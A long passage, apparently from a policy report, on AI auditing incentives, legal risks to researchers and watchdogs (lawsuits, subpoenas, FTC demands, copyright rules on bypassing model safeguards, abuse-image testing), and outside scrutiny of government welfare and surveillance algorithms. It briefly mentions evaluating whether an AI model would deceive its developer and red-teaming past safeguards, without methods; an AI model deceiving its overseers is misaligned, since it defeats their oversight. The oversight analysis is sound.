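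The proposal includes four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for developers of advanced AI. At Level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. At Level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but readers of an audit could at least see from its level how much of it rested on trust in the company.

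Another argument for private firms is that auditors who charge developers can compete with them on pay, and their income grows as more companies need audits. Public bodies usually have to follow civil service pay scales, and the EU's AI Office has struggled to hire. Nonprofits struggle too. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment, especially given how quickly pay at AI companies was rising. If the main constraint is a shortage of qualified people, private fees could increase their number faster than taxes or donations.

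The main objection to paid audits is that they can reassure people without good reason. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that audits without clear standards can give false assurance. A dispute over the hiring software company HireVue shows how customers can be misled even when the auditor is competent and writes nothing false. In 2021, HireVue publicised a favourable audit that it had commissioned from ORCAA, a well-known algorithm auditing firm. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that the audit had covered only one narrow use of the software, while the company's announcement suggested a much broader approval.

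*Frontier AI Auditing* recognises the danger, although several of its contributors work for organisations that could benefit from more auditing. It calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since 2002. This body could take away an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. The paper also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

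The Gujarat results support using private auditors, since private firms reported fairly accurately once the rules changed. They also suggest that a larger and richer auditing industry would not by itself produce honest audits. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and competition between them pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. Extra firms would have given plants more chances to find a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have changed much without the repeat checks, because auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on writing the same reports.

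The method of payment is therefore more urgent than its place in *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests. Disclosure and waiting periods would help, but Gujarat already had recertification, a limit on repeat audits and the threat of disqualification, and auditors there still feared losing clients. The 2002 reforms to US company auditing did not remove that fear either, because companies still choose and pay their auditors.

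The comparison between factories and AI companies is limited because six AI companies are a much smaller market than hundreds of plants. An auditor caught lying might lose its reputation with all six at once. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, but they think the recent record of American financial auditing shows that reputation is not enough. Having few clients can also make an auditor more timid, because losing one of six would seriously hurt its business.

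Repeat checks would also be much harder for AI than for pollution. The colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe and compare two numbers, but two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about whether an AI model would deceive its developer. Rechecking a random 20% of six companies would mean about one repeat audit per round, and even that would require a second team with equally deep access. Repeat checks would work best for narrow claims, such as whether a monitoring system catches a known kind of attack. For broader judgments, who chooses the auditor matters even more, because a biased conclusion would be harder to expose.

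The six companies could adopt part of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But the regulator there required plants to accept the auditor they were assigned. An AI company that disliked its auditor could leave a voluntary scheme, and that possibility would put pressure on whoever assigned the auditors.

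## What legal risks do watchdogs run?

Defending a lawsuit can cost a watchdog far more than the research that provoked it. Companies can close researchers' accounts or sue them, prosecutors can charge them over certain kinds of tests, and government agencies can demand their records. Some watchdogs that won these disputes still had to dismiss staff.

### Broken terms of service

Almost everyone who tests an online system has agreed to its terms of service, which commonly forbid fake accounts and automated copying. If a researcher breaks the terms, the company can close the account without a court order or sue for breach of contract.

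In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who ran the Ad Observatory at New York University. The project collected political advertisements from the browsers of thousands of volunteers, along with Facebook's explanation of why each person had seen an advertisement, which Facebook's public archive left out. Facebook had told the researchers to stop in October 2020. It argued that they were collecting data about people who had not consented, and that its 2019 privacy settlement with the FTC required it to act.

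Mozilla had reviewed the software and found no privacy problem. A senior FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research, and Facebook conceded that the settlement had not required it to close the accounts. But the letter did not oblige Facebook to reopen them, and the researchers had also been using them to study vaccine misinformation.

AlgorithmWatch shut down its Instagram project in July 2021 because it feared a lawsuit from Facebook, which owns Instagram. About 1,500 volunteers had sent the group data from their feeds, which suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May, Facebook told the group that the project broke its terms and raised the possibility of "more formal engagement". AlgorithmWatch understood this as a threat to sue, though Facebook denied making one. The group deleted the data, and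 no judge considered whether the project was lawful, because the group did not think it could afford a court case.

AI companies have the same power over accounts. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near copies of film stills. X has gone further, and since November 2024 its terms have required anyone who views or collects more than a million posts in a day to pay $15,000 per million. A team that copied 100 million posts at that pace would owe $1.5 million.

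### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. Companies can also sue under it. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding access, then creating a few fake job-seeker profiles to test a recruitment site for discrimination could be a crime.

Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, three other academics and a news publisher sued the government in 2016 to settle whether breaking a website's terms was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Almost four years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that it was not in itself a crime. He dismissed the case because the researchers' plans were therefore not criminal.

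The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate for money. The court held that people exceed their authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not if they misuse information they are entitled to see. It left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop companies from suing, and it does not clearly cover testing for racial bias.

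Researchers can still lose a lawsuit under contract law. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that the company hiQ Labs had probably not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by copying public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn then won on its contract claim, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. The appeals court's ruling gives people who copy public pages less reason to fear prison, but a judgment of that size could close a small nonprofit.

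US copyright law raises a separate problem because it generally prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already covers security research. In 2024 researchers sought another for studying bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, and the Justice Department supported the idea. The Librarian refused it that October on the advice of the Copyright Office, which said the researchers' main obstacles were account suspensions and terms of service. An exemption would indeed not have restored suspended accounts, but researchers still do not know whether getting past a model's safeguards counts as bypassing a lock. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

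### Tests that produce illegal images

A tester who asks an image generator for a sexual abuse image of a child, to check whether it will make one, may commit a crime if it does. US federal law covers many computer-generated images as well as photographs and has no general exception for safety testing. British law also covers AI-generated images.

Testers can work around the problem by checking separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can produce adult pornography. A model that can do both can probably combine them. But testers cannot learn this way whether the developer's safeguards would block the combination, which is what the developer and the public most need to know.

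In November 2025 the British government proposed a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular testers to check AI models before release without risking prosecution for the images the models produced. These testers could include AI developers and child protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed.

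Ministers would decide who could test, so a journalist or an unapproved campaign group would remain at legal risk. Keeping the permission narrow makes sense, because a general defence of "testing" would give offenders an excuse. Watchdogs cannot do this kind of oversight alone, even if they have the skill and the money, because only the state can make the test lawful.

### X against two critics

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the group reported a rise in hate speech on the network. The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* describes X's complaint that the group had improperly obtained data and selected posts to run a "scare campaign" against advertisers. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

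X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate mainly for breach of contract and computer misuse. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the group's reports were false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024) and concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. In a passage quoted by YubaNet, he wrote that it would be different if the publications were defamatory, but that X had "carefully avoided saying that they are". X appealed.

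The EFF, a digital rights group, had argued that X's ban on scraping should be void because it was against the public interest. The ruling did not void the ban, but it stopped X from using a contract to recover losses caused by published criticism. A company could therefore still sue over the scraping itself.

By then X had also sued Media Matters for America, a left-leaning group that monitors the media. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that X had placed major brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts, and several companies suspended their advertising. X did not deny that the ads had appeared beside such posts, but alleged that the group had used an account that followed only extremists and big brands, and had refreshed its feed until this happened. Such a test, like the Wall Street Journal's test with automated TikTok accounts, shows what can happen but not how often, and a watchdog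 that fails to distinguish the two gives the company something to sue over.

The two cases went very differently, partly because of where X filed them. X sued the Center in California, which has a law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). The Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that such laws let courts dismiss retaliatory suits early and let defendants recover their lawyers' fees. X avoided such a law by suing Media Matters in federal court in Texas. Fortune (2024) reported that Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss that case because Media Matters had targeted companies headquartered in the area, such as AT&T.

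The parties then argued for years over where the case should be heard and what documents had to be handed over. O'Connor refused to move the case to California, and in July 2025 an appeals court told him to reconsider because he had not analysed the request properly (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid*, 2025). In April 2026 a Texas federal judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). X had been asking for the names for about a year.

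X's subsidiaries had also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge ordered X to stop the Irish case because X's own terms of service required such disputes to go to California. MediaPost's *Media Matters Must Face Musk Suit In Ireland, Court Rules* reports that he thought the group's first lawyers had "simply missed this issue". In *Media Matters for America v. X Corp* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. It held that Media Matters had given up the right to object by litigating in Ireland for over a year without mentioning the clause. X has since changed its terms to send disputes to Texas, so its next critic may not have a similar clause to invoke.

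Media Matters spent more than $15 million on legal fees in 20 months, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Advocate's *Liberal watchdog Media Matters is in serious trouble after being sued*. The group lost major donors and considered closing. Settlement talks failed after Musk's side demanded a full retraction, the group's assets and its dissolution. Media Matters had laid off about a dozen people in May 2024, and *Media Matters' Musk Mayhem* (Darcy, 2026) reported further layoffs two years later. By then, no court had decided whether the Media Matters article was misleading.

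### OpenAI's subpoenas

A watchdog can also get drawn into a lawsuit between other parties. In US civil cases, each side can use a subpoena to demand relevant documents from outsiders. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. In 2025, while defending itself in that case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

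OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas because several organisations had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued, and it wanted to know whether he was funding or coordinating them. Encode had also filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Questions about Musk's involvement were legitimate in a lawsuit with him. But Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had also asked for his communications about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode had supported and OpenAI had not. Those communications had much less to do with Musk's claims. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home.

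The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that Musk did not fund the group and that the subpoena had made insurers unwilling to cover it against claims over its work. A large organisation can operate without such cover, but a tiny one has to consider whether its next report could bankrupt it. In February 2026, the Midas Project nevertheless accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

### The FTC's demands to media monitors

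In May 2025 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Media Matters and to two organizations that rate news sites: the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British nonprofit that rates their risk of disinformation, and NewsGuard, a company that rates their reliability. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspected such groups of helping advertisers collude to boycott conservative media, possibly in violation of antitrust law.

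Competing companies can break the law by agreeing not to buy from someone, so an agency may have good reason to ask who organised a boycott. The FTC's case for questioning GDI was stronger than its case for questioning Media Matters, because GDI licensed a list of risky websites to advertising companies. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC argued that licensing the list was a commercial activity, not journalism. GDI replied that it did not buy, sell or direct any advertising and that its subscribers made their own decisions.

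Media Matters sued, alleging that the FTC was punishing it for its reporting. Under the First Amendment, a plaintiff making that claim must show that its speech was protected, that the official response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. Causation is usually the hardest to prove because an official may have a sound reason to investigate a group he also dislikes.

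A district judge blocked the FTC's demand in August 2025. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the federal appeals court for Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused by two votes to one to suspend her order. The majority pointed to several facts that together suggested retaliation:

- Ferguson had called for investigations because "progressives" fighting disinformation would not give up.
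- He had hired senior staff who had publicly insulted Media Matters.
- The demand did not explain which law Media Matters might have broken, although a statute required it to.
- It covered 20 categories of records, including the group's methods for evaluating news and the data and code behind its studies.

The FTC did not dispute the accuracy of the original article. It argued that Media Matters should wait to sue until the agency asked a court to enforce the demand, which is the usual rule. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the group could sue at once because the demand was already doing damage. Partners had stopped communicating with Media Matters, and its editors had dropped a story about the FTC's terms for an advertising merger. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls it "almost unheard of" for a court to block an agency's demand at that stage.

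The ruling was preliminary, and the majority stressed that the facts were unusual and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that Judge Justin Walker, who dissented, thought the evidence of retaliation "sparse". The FTC warned that the order could weaken government investigations generally. That is a reasonable worry, since many companies under investigation could point to their own past criticism of the government.

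The appeal ended without a full decision. On 16 April 2026, three days after the court heard arguments, the FTC withdrew its demands to all three organisations, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved its concerns. Media Matters accused it of trying to avoid defeat, but dropped its own case in May, after the FTC agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair*, 2025). A Supreme Court decision that spring in favour of an anti-abortion pregnancy centre may help others challenge such demands early, and Media Matters argued that it did (Dreid, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*, 2026).

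The FTC also withdrew its demand against GDI, but GDI had already lost most of its staff. GDI said in its lawsuit that since November 2024 it had shrunk from 22 employees to four, lost about $1 million in funding and stopped publishing its list. The decline began six months before the FTC's demand, when Ferguson publicly accused GDI of leading boycotts, so the demand cannot account for all of it. The withdrawal did not bring back the staff or the funders. NewsGuard had handed over more than 41,000 pages by the time the FTC gave up, and its lawyers were still arguing before the D.C. Circuit in October about the harm it had suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

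### Visa bans

In December 2025, the State Department used immigration law to bar five Europeans from the United States. Four were campaigners: Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of GDI; and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. The fifth was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped write the Digital Services Act. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of pressing American platforms to censor American opinions.

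Judges had to infer the FTC's motive from hostile remarks and timing. The State Department openly gave the campaigners' work as its reason, though it called that work coercion rather than speech. Breton had held regulatory power over the platforms, but the other four could only persuade, complain or go to court.

Ahmed was living in the United States as a permanent resident, and his wife and child are American citizens. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. Foreigners who are outside the country are far less likely to win in court, because American judges rarely overturn decisions about whom to admit. A European group can still publish after a ban, and the Center released its estimate of Grok's sexualised images a month later. But banned leaders may be unable to meet American companies, donors or legislators in person.

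### The plan to question METR

When the FTC's investigation of the leading AI developers became public in September 2026, officials confirmed that it also covered METR. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency was examining whether companies had broken the FTC Act, its main consumer protection law. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) describes the investigation as concerning the risk that AI poses to consumers. In mid-October, a source told Curi (2026), for *Scoop*, that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow those to OpenAI and Anthropic.

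METR sells nothing to consumers, so it makes more sense as a witness than as a suspect. Its staff have read transcripts and interviewed employees at companies under investigation, which is evidence a competent agency would not ignore. Coverage of the plan does not describe public attacks on METR like those on Media Matters. However, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) presents METR as one of the organisations under investigation, and the FTC has not publicly clarified METR's role.

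The contents of a demand would reveal more about its purpose. A request for METR's records of the Hugging Face attack would fit a consumer protection case. A request for its donor lists, its contacts with reporters or everything it has written about AI policy would look more like the demand to Media Matters.

Even a proper request could make METR's work harder. The FTC can get a company's documents from the company, but METR's notes of conversations with employees may exist nowhere else. Employees already have reason for caution after the dismissals at OpenAI, and they may say less if they expect a federal agency to read those notes. METR would also have to pay lawyers to review what it handed over, and the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages.

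### What a safe harbour would cover

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts. Companies could let universities or another independent body approve researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal to anyone whose account they suspended. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed a letter supporting the idea.

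The account protection matters because automated systems suspend people who repeatedly ask for forbidden material, and good testers do this. Companies can reasonably object that criminals would also call themselves researchers. Approving researchers in advance mostly solves this problem, but it takes time and favours people with university backing. Letting suspended users appeal opens the protection to unknown researchers, although they may lose access halfway through a test. The proposal also tries to keep companies from deciding alone what counts as good faith, because a company with that power could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

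Companies have adopted legal protections for researchers more readily than technical ones. Several developers already protected security researchers, but usually only within the scope of their bug bounties. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue over it and to relax terms of service that would forbid it. This can also protect researchers from prosecution, because liability under the computer-misuse law depends on whether the owner authorised the access. But the safe harbour covers only the systems of companies that adopt it.

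| Threat | Would a company's safe harbour stop it? |
|---|---|
| Closed accounts | Yes, if it protects accounts as well as barring lawsuits |
| Claims over scraping or fake accounts | Yes, if the company allows those methods |
| Lawsuits over published findings | Only if the promise covers publication |
| Prosecution over abuse images | No, because only the state can permit the test |
| Subpoenas in someone else's lawsuit | No |
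| Demands from government agencies | No |
| Visa bans | No |

Companies that are likely to sue watchdogs are the least likely to promise not to. In both of its cases, X complained mainly that advertisers had left after reading the reports, and a promise not to sue over testing would not have covered that complaint. A law could bind companies that refuse to make such promises. Members of Congress have introduced bills to protect researchers who collect platform data with proper privacy safeguards, but none has passed.

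The Freedom of the Press Foundation wants Congress to pass an anti-SLAPP law that would apply in every federal court. Companies could then no longer avoid anti-SLAPP protections by suing in Texas, and a watchdog that won early could recover its legal fees. But the watchdog would have to pay its lawyers until then, and the law would not limit the records that an agency can demand.

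## Can watchdogs check governments' own algorithms?

When a government's own algorithm harms people, the same government has to put things right. Pressure that works on a company may fail here. Rite Aid could switch off its cameras to protect its reputation with shoppers, but people who live on a benefit cannot switch to another provider, and a minister may win votes by looking tough on fraud. Outsiders have investigated such systems in countries with very different courts and information laws, and their results have varied widely.

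### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of defrauding the childcare allowance, often over small paperwork errors. It demanded that they repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. A risk-scoring model helped officials choose which claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model gave parents without Dutch nationality higher risk scores.

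The software was only part of the problem, because families could lose their whole allowance over a small error, and that rule would have ruined people under a fairer model too. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom based in the Netherlands, notes that it is still unclear how large a role the model played.

The evidence came out slowly. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up accused parents' cases in 2014. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of about 230 families in 2017, and from 2018 journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, together with two members of parliament, obtained internal documents. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had for years upheld the demands for full repayment and changed its position only in October 2019. The data-protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.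 That December a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later.

Every parent whom the state recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000. Officials had assessed all the applications, more than 69,000, by the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). The state had paid over €1.7 billion by then, with an average of about €40,400 per parent, according to government answers published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). About 60% received only the minimum, so the other 40% must have averaged roughly €56,000. Families who used every part of the scheme, including help with debts, received about €117,500 in money and support, according to an answer to the lower house (Tweede Kamer). That figure excludes additional damages, for which 286 more parents applied in April and May 2026 (Officiële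 Bekendmakingen, the government's publication site).

These sums are large by the standards of public-sector algorithms. But a family that complained to the Ombudsman before his 2017 report may have waited more than eight years for its final assessment.

### A ruling without the model

SyRI, another Dutch system, combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to pick out people for fraud investigations. Cities used it in poor neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state in March 2018, and a trade union federation and two well-known writers joined them. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection.

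In *NJCM and others v. the State of the Netherlands* (5 February 2020), the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges reasoned that nobody outside the government could check how the system reached its results or whether it discriminated, and that the law contained too few safeguards to make up for this.

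The campaigners won without seeing the model. To prove bias, they would have needed files the state withheld, but the judges counted that secrecy against the state. This argument is probably the most useful legal one for a watchdog that cannot get access. It requires a court that can rule on whether a statute violates a right, and a government that obeys the ruling.

The state did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. Nobody received compensation, because the coalition had challenged the law and not claimed damages for individuals. The ruling also did not end this kind of data-sharing. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between authorities, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

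### Rotterdam's welfare files

Lighthouse Reports gained much deeper access to a government system in Rotterdam. From 2017 the city used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients each year. Investigators sometimes searched people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes to find out whether they lived alone.

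The reporters had sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over its code. It also released the finished model, but only after months of negotiation and when a court case looked possible. It withheld the training records on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising them instead. The reporters then found the records, without names, in the code of the web page that displayed the charts. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) that most municipalities are less forthcoming, and that even Rotterdam sent the training records by accident.

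The reporters had the model on their own computers, so they could test each of its 315 inputs. To test the effect of sex, they scored the training records twice, once with everyone marked as a man and once as a woman, much as Rickman did with care notes. Being female, young or a parent raised a person's score, as did speaking poor Dutch, which is closely linked to ethnic background.

The test was limited because the reporters had no figures on the model's accuracy for different groups, so they could not say whether women with high scores broke the rules more or less often than men with high scores. The training records also did not represent all the city's welfare recipients. Even so, the city's own evaluation counted against the model, which found violations only 50% more often than random selection. If one random check in ten found a violation, the model's choices would find about one in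 seven. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* confirms that the city had also written code to test for bias but never run it. The same article reports that France's family benefits agency had never audited its own model for bias.

Rotterdam put its model on hold in mid-2021, more than a year before it gave the model to journalists. An account carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the pause to outside auditors with government backing, who had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data risked biased results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) dates the model's end to 2023, after the journalists' investigation. Public auditors found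 problems with the model before the journalists did, but the reporting may well have kept it from coming back, and other cities learned a good deal from the coverage. There is no sign that people investigated because of the model received compensation.

A scoring method can stay in use after the authorities end one program that uses it. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes an older Dutch scorecard for welfare fraud that the authorities phased out nationally in 2020. Reporters learned through information requests that several municipalities were still using other software with exactly the same scoring.

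### Sweden and Australia

Sweden has one of the world's oldest laws on public access to official documents, but its Social Insurance Agency would not explain how it chose parents for fraud checks on the benefit for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* instead obtained data on more than 6,000 people the agency had investigated in 2017 from the state inspectorate that supervises it. In November 2024 they reported that the system disproportionately flagged women, low earners and people with foreign backgrounds.

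The inspectorate criticised the system for unequal treatment as early as 2018, but the agency rejected the criticism. The agency reportedly stopped using the system in 2025, while Sweden's data-protection authority was examining it. Like many private watchdogs, the inspectorate, a public body, had the right data but no power to give orders, and it achieved nothing for about seven years.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much cruder than any of these models. From 2015 the welfare department took people's annual income from tax office records, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and demanded repayment if the result did not match the income they had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, so an honest claimant appears to owe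 money.

People could see the mistake in their own letters. A volunteer campaign, #NotMyDebt, began collecting their stories in late 2016, and legal aid lawyers looked for a case. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that such debts had no legal basis. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. When one woman sued in the Federal Court, the department dropped her debt, which left the judges with little to decide. In November 2019 the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato with Victoria Legal Aid, and stopped raising debts by averaging alone.

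The refunds came to about A$750 million. A class action settlement added A$112 million in 2021, and the judge who approved it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the scheme before it began. After those findings, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. Campaigners could not have forced the government to disclose the legal advice, and without it the victims would have had a weaker claim to the 2025 payment.

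### Cancelled welfare in Telangana and Serbia

In the Indian state of Telangana, software called Samagra Vedika links records from government databases to decide whether a household is too well off for subsidised food. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, investigated it with Al Jazeera through information requests and interviews with people who had lost their food cards. *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes Bismillah Bee, a widow whose family the system turned down because it confused her late husband, a rickshaw driver, with a car owner who had a similar name.

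Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, though the software was not in use for that whole period and did not cause every cancellation. An activist, S. Q. Masood, took the matter to India's Supreme Court, which in April 2022 ordered officials to recheck the cancelled cards. By that July they had processed about 206,000 applications and found about 15,500 households eligible, or 7.5% of applications. That rate is only a rough guide to the error because people who had moved, died or given up did not apply, and officials were reviewing their own department's decisions.

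The court's order restored food to some families but did not stop the state from using the software. The state would not release the source code, citing the rights of the company that made it. Some families had gone without subsidised food for years, and there is no sign that the state compensated them.

Serbia's Social Card, in use since March 2022, also combines data about people on social assistance and alerts social workers when a person's income or property appears to have changed. The A11 Initiative, a legal aid group in Belgrade, gathered evidence from clients whose payments had stopped. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) includes the case of a Roma woman who lost her assistance because the system treated a donation towards her daughter's funeral as income. Tens of thousands fewer people received assistance by the following year, but the published totals do not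 separate those wrongly removed from those who found work or left the country.

A11 asked for the source code, but the ministry refused. In 2022, A11 also asked the Constitutional Court to review the law. The challenge raised a legal question much like the one in the SyRI case, but the court had not ruled by the time of Amnesty's December 2023 report, and the system was still running.

### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

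The city of Buenos Aires began scanning faces in underground stations and streets in April 2019 to find people wanted by the courts. That July, police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days for a robbery committed by another man with the same name. The system had matched his face correctly, but someone had entered the wrong identity number in the list of fugitives.

A small digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), sent the city detailed information requests and then sued. Judge Roberto Gallardo obtained records that no requester would have received. They indicated that the city had asked the national identity register for data on millions of people, although the list of fugitives had only about 40,000 names. Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022. Another judge declared its use unconstitutional that September, and an appeals court agreed in 2023,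 ruling that the city had to put proper controls in place before switching the system back on.

This was a clear win for a watchdog in a country whose institutions are not among the strongest, but it depended on one determined judge with the power to demand records. The case concerned the system's legality, so it brought no damages for people whom the police had wrongly stopped. It also did not make officials elsewhere in Argentina more open. A consultant told CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, that the national government had not answered requests about a security unit it set up in 2024 to use AI for tasks including monitoring social media.

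### Health premiums in Kenya

Kenya's Social Health Authority has used an algorithm since October 2024 to set health insurance premiums for people without payslips, who make up more than 80% of the workforce. They answer questions about things like their roof, toilet and radio. A formula then estimates what the household spends, and the annual premium is 2.75% of that estimate.

Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative newsroom, worked with Lighthouse Reports and *The Guardian* to test it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*, the reporters asked the authority for the formula in August 2025 and got no acknowledgement. They complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered the authority to respond. In November it sent the formula and the list of 43 variables, but not their weights. The reporters estimated the weights from the government survey the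 authority had used, which covered 17,000 households.

Among the poorest households, their version overestimated spending in 80% of cases and got it right in 16%. It underestimated more than 60% of the richest. This follows from how such a formula works. The model explains only a share of the differences between households, a share that statisticians call R², and it guesses close to the average for the rest. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses,

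average predicted gap from the mean = R² × true gap

The model's R² was 0.46 in rural areas and 0.66 in towns. For a rural household living on half the typical amount, the model's estimate will average about 73% of the typical amount (0.5 to the power 0.46), making the premium 45% too high. For a rural household living on twice the typical amount, the estimate will average about 1.4 times the typical amount, making the premium 31% too low.

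The authority may have corrected its figures in ways it did not disclose, so the reconstruction may not match the real system exactly. But IDinsight, a consultancy the authority had hired to evaluate the tool, reached a similar conclusion before the launch, calling the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The reporters also tested IDinsight's proposed changes and found that they placed fewer low-income households in the right band, 47% compared with 54%.

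David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, defended the choice to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication that published the investigation. He argued that a poor person who is charged too much can appeal, whereas a rich person who is charged too little will never say so. His point about incentives is fair, but this approach relies on the people with the least time and money to correct the errors. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, was already in hospital with a broken leg when she learned that she owed 7,800 shillings (about $60).

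The authority did not answer the reporters' questions before publication. Two days after the documentary came out in May 2026, the authority defended the tool as equitable and protective of poor households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). Africa Uncensored replied that the main questions were still open (People Daily, 2026, *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA After exposé*). No court or regulator is known to have stopped the tool or ordered refunds.

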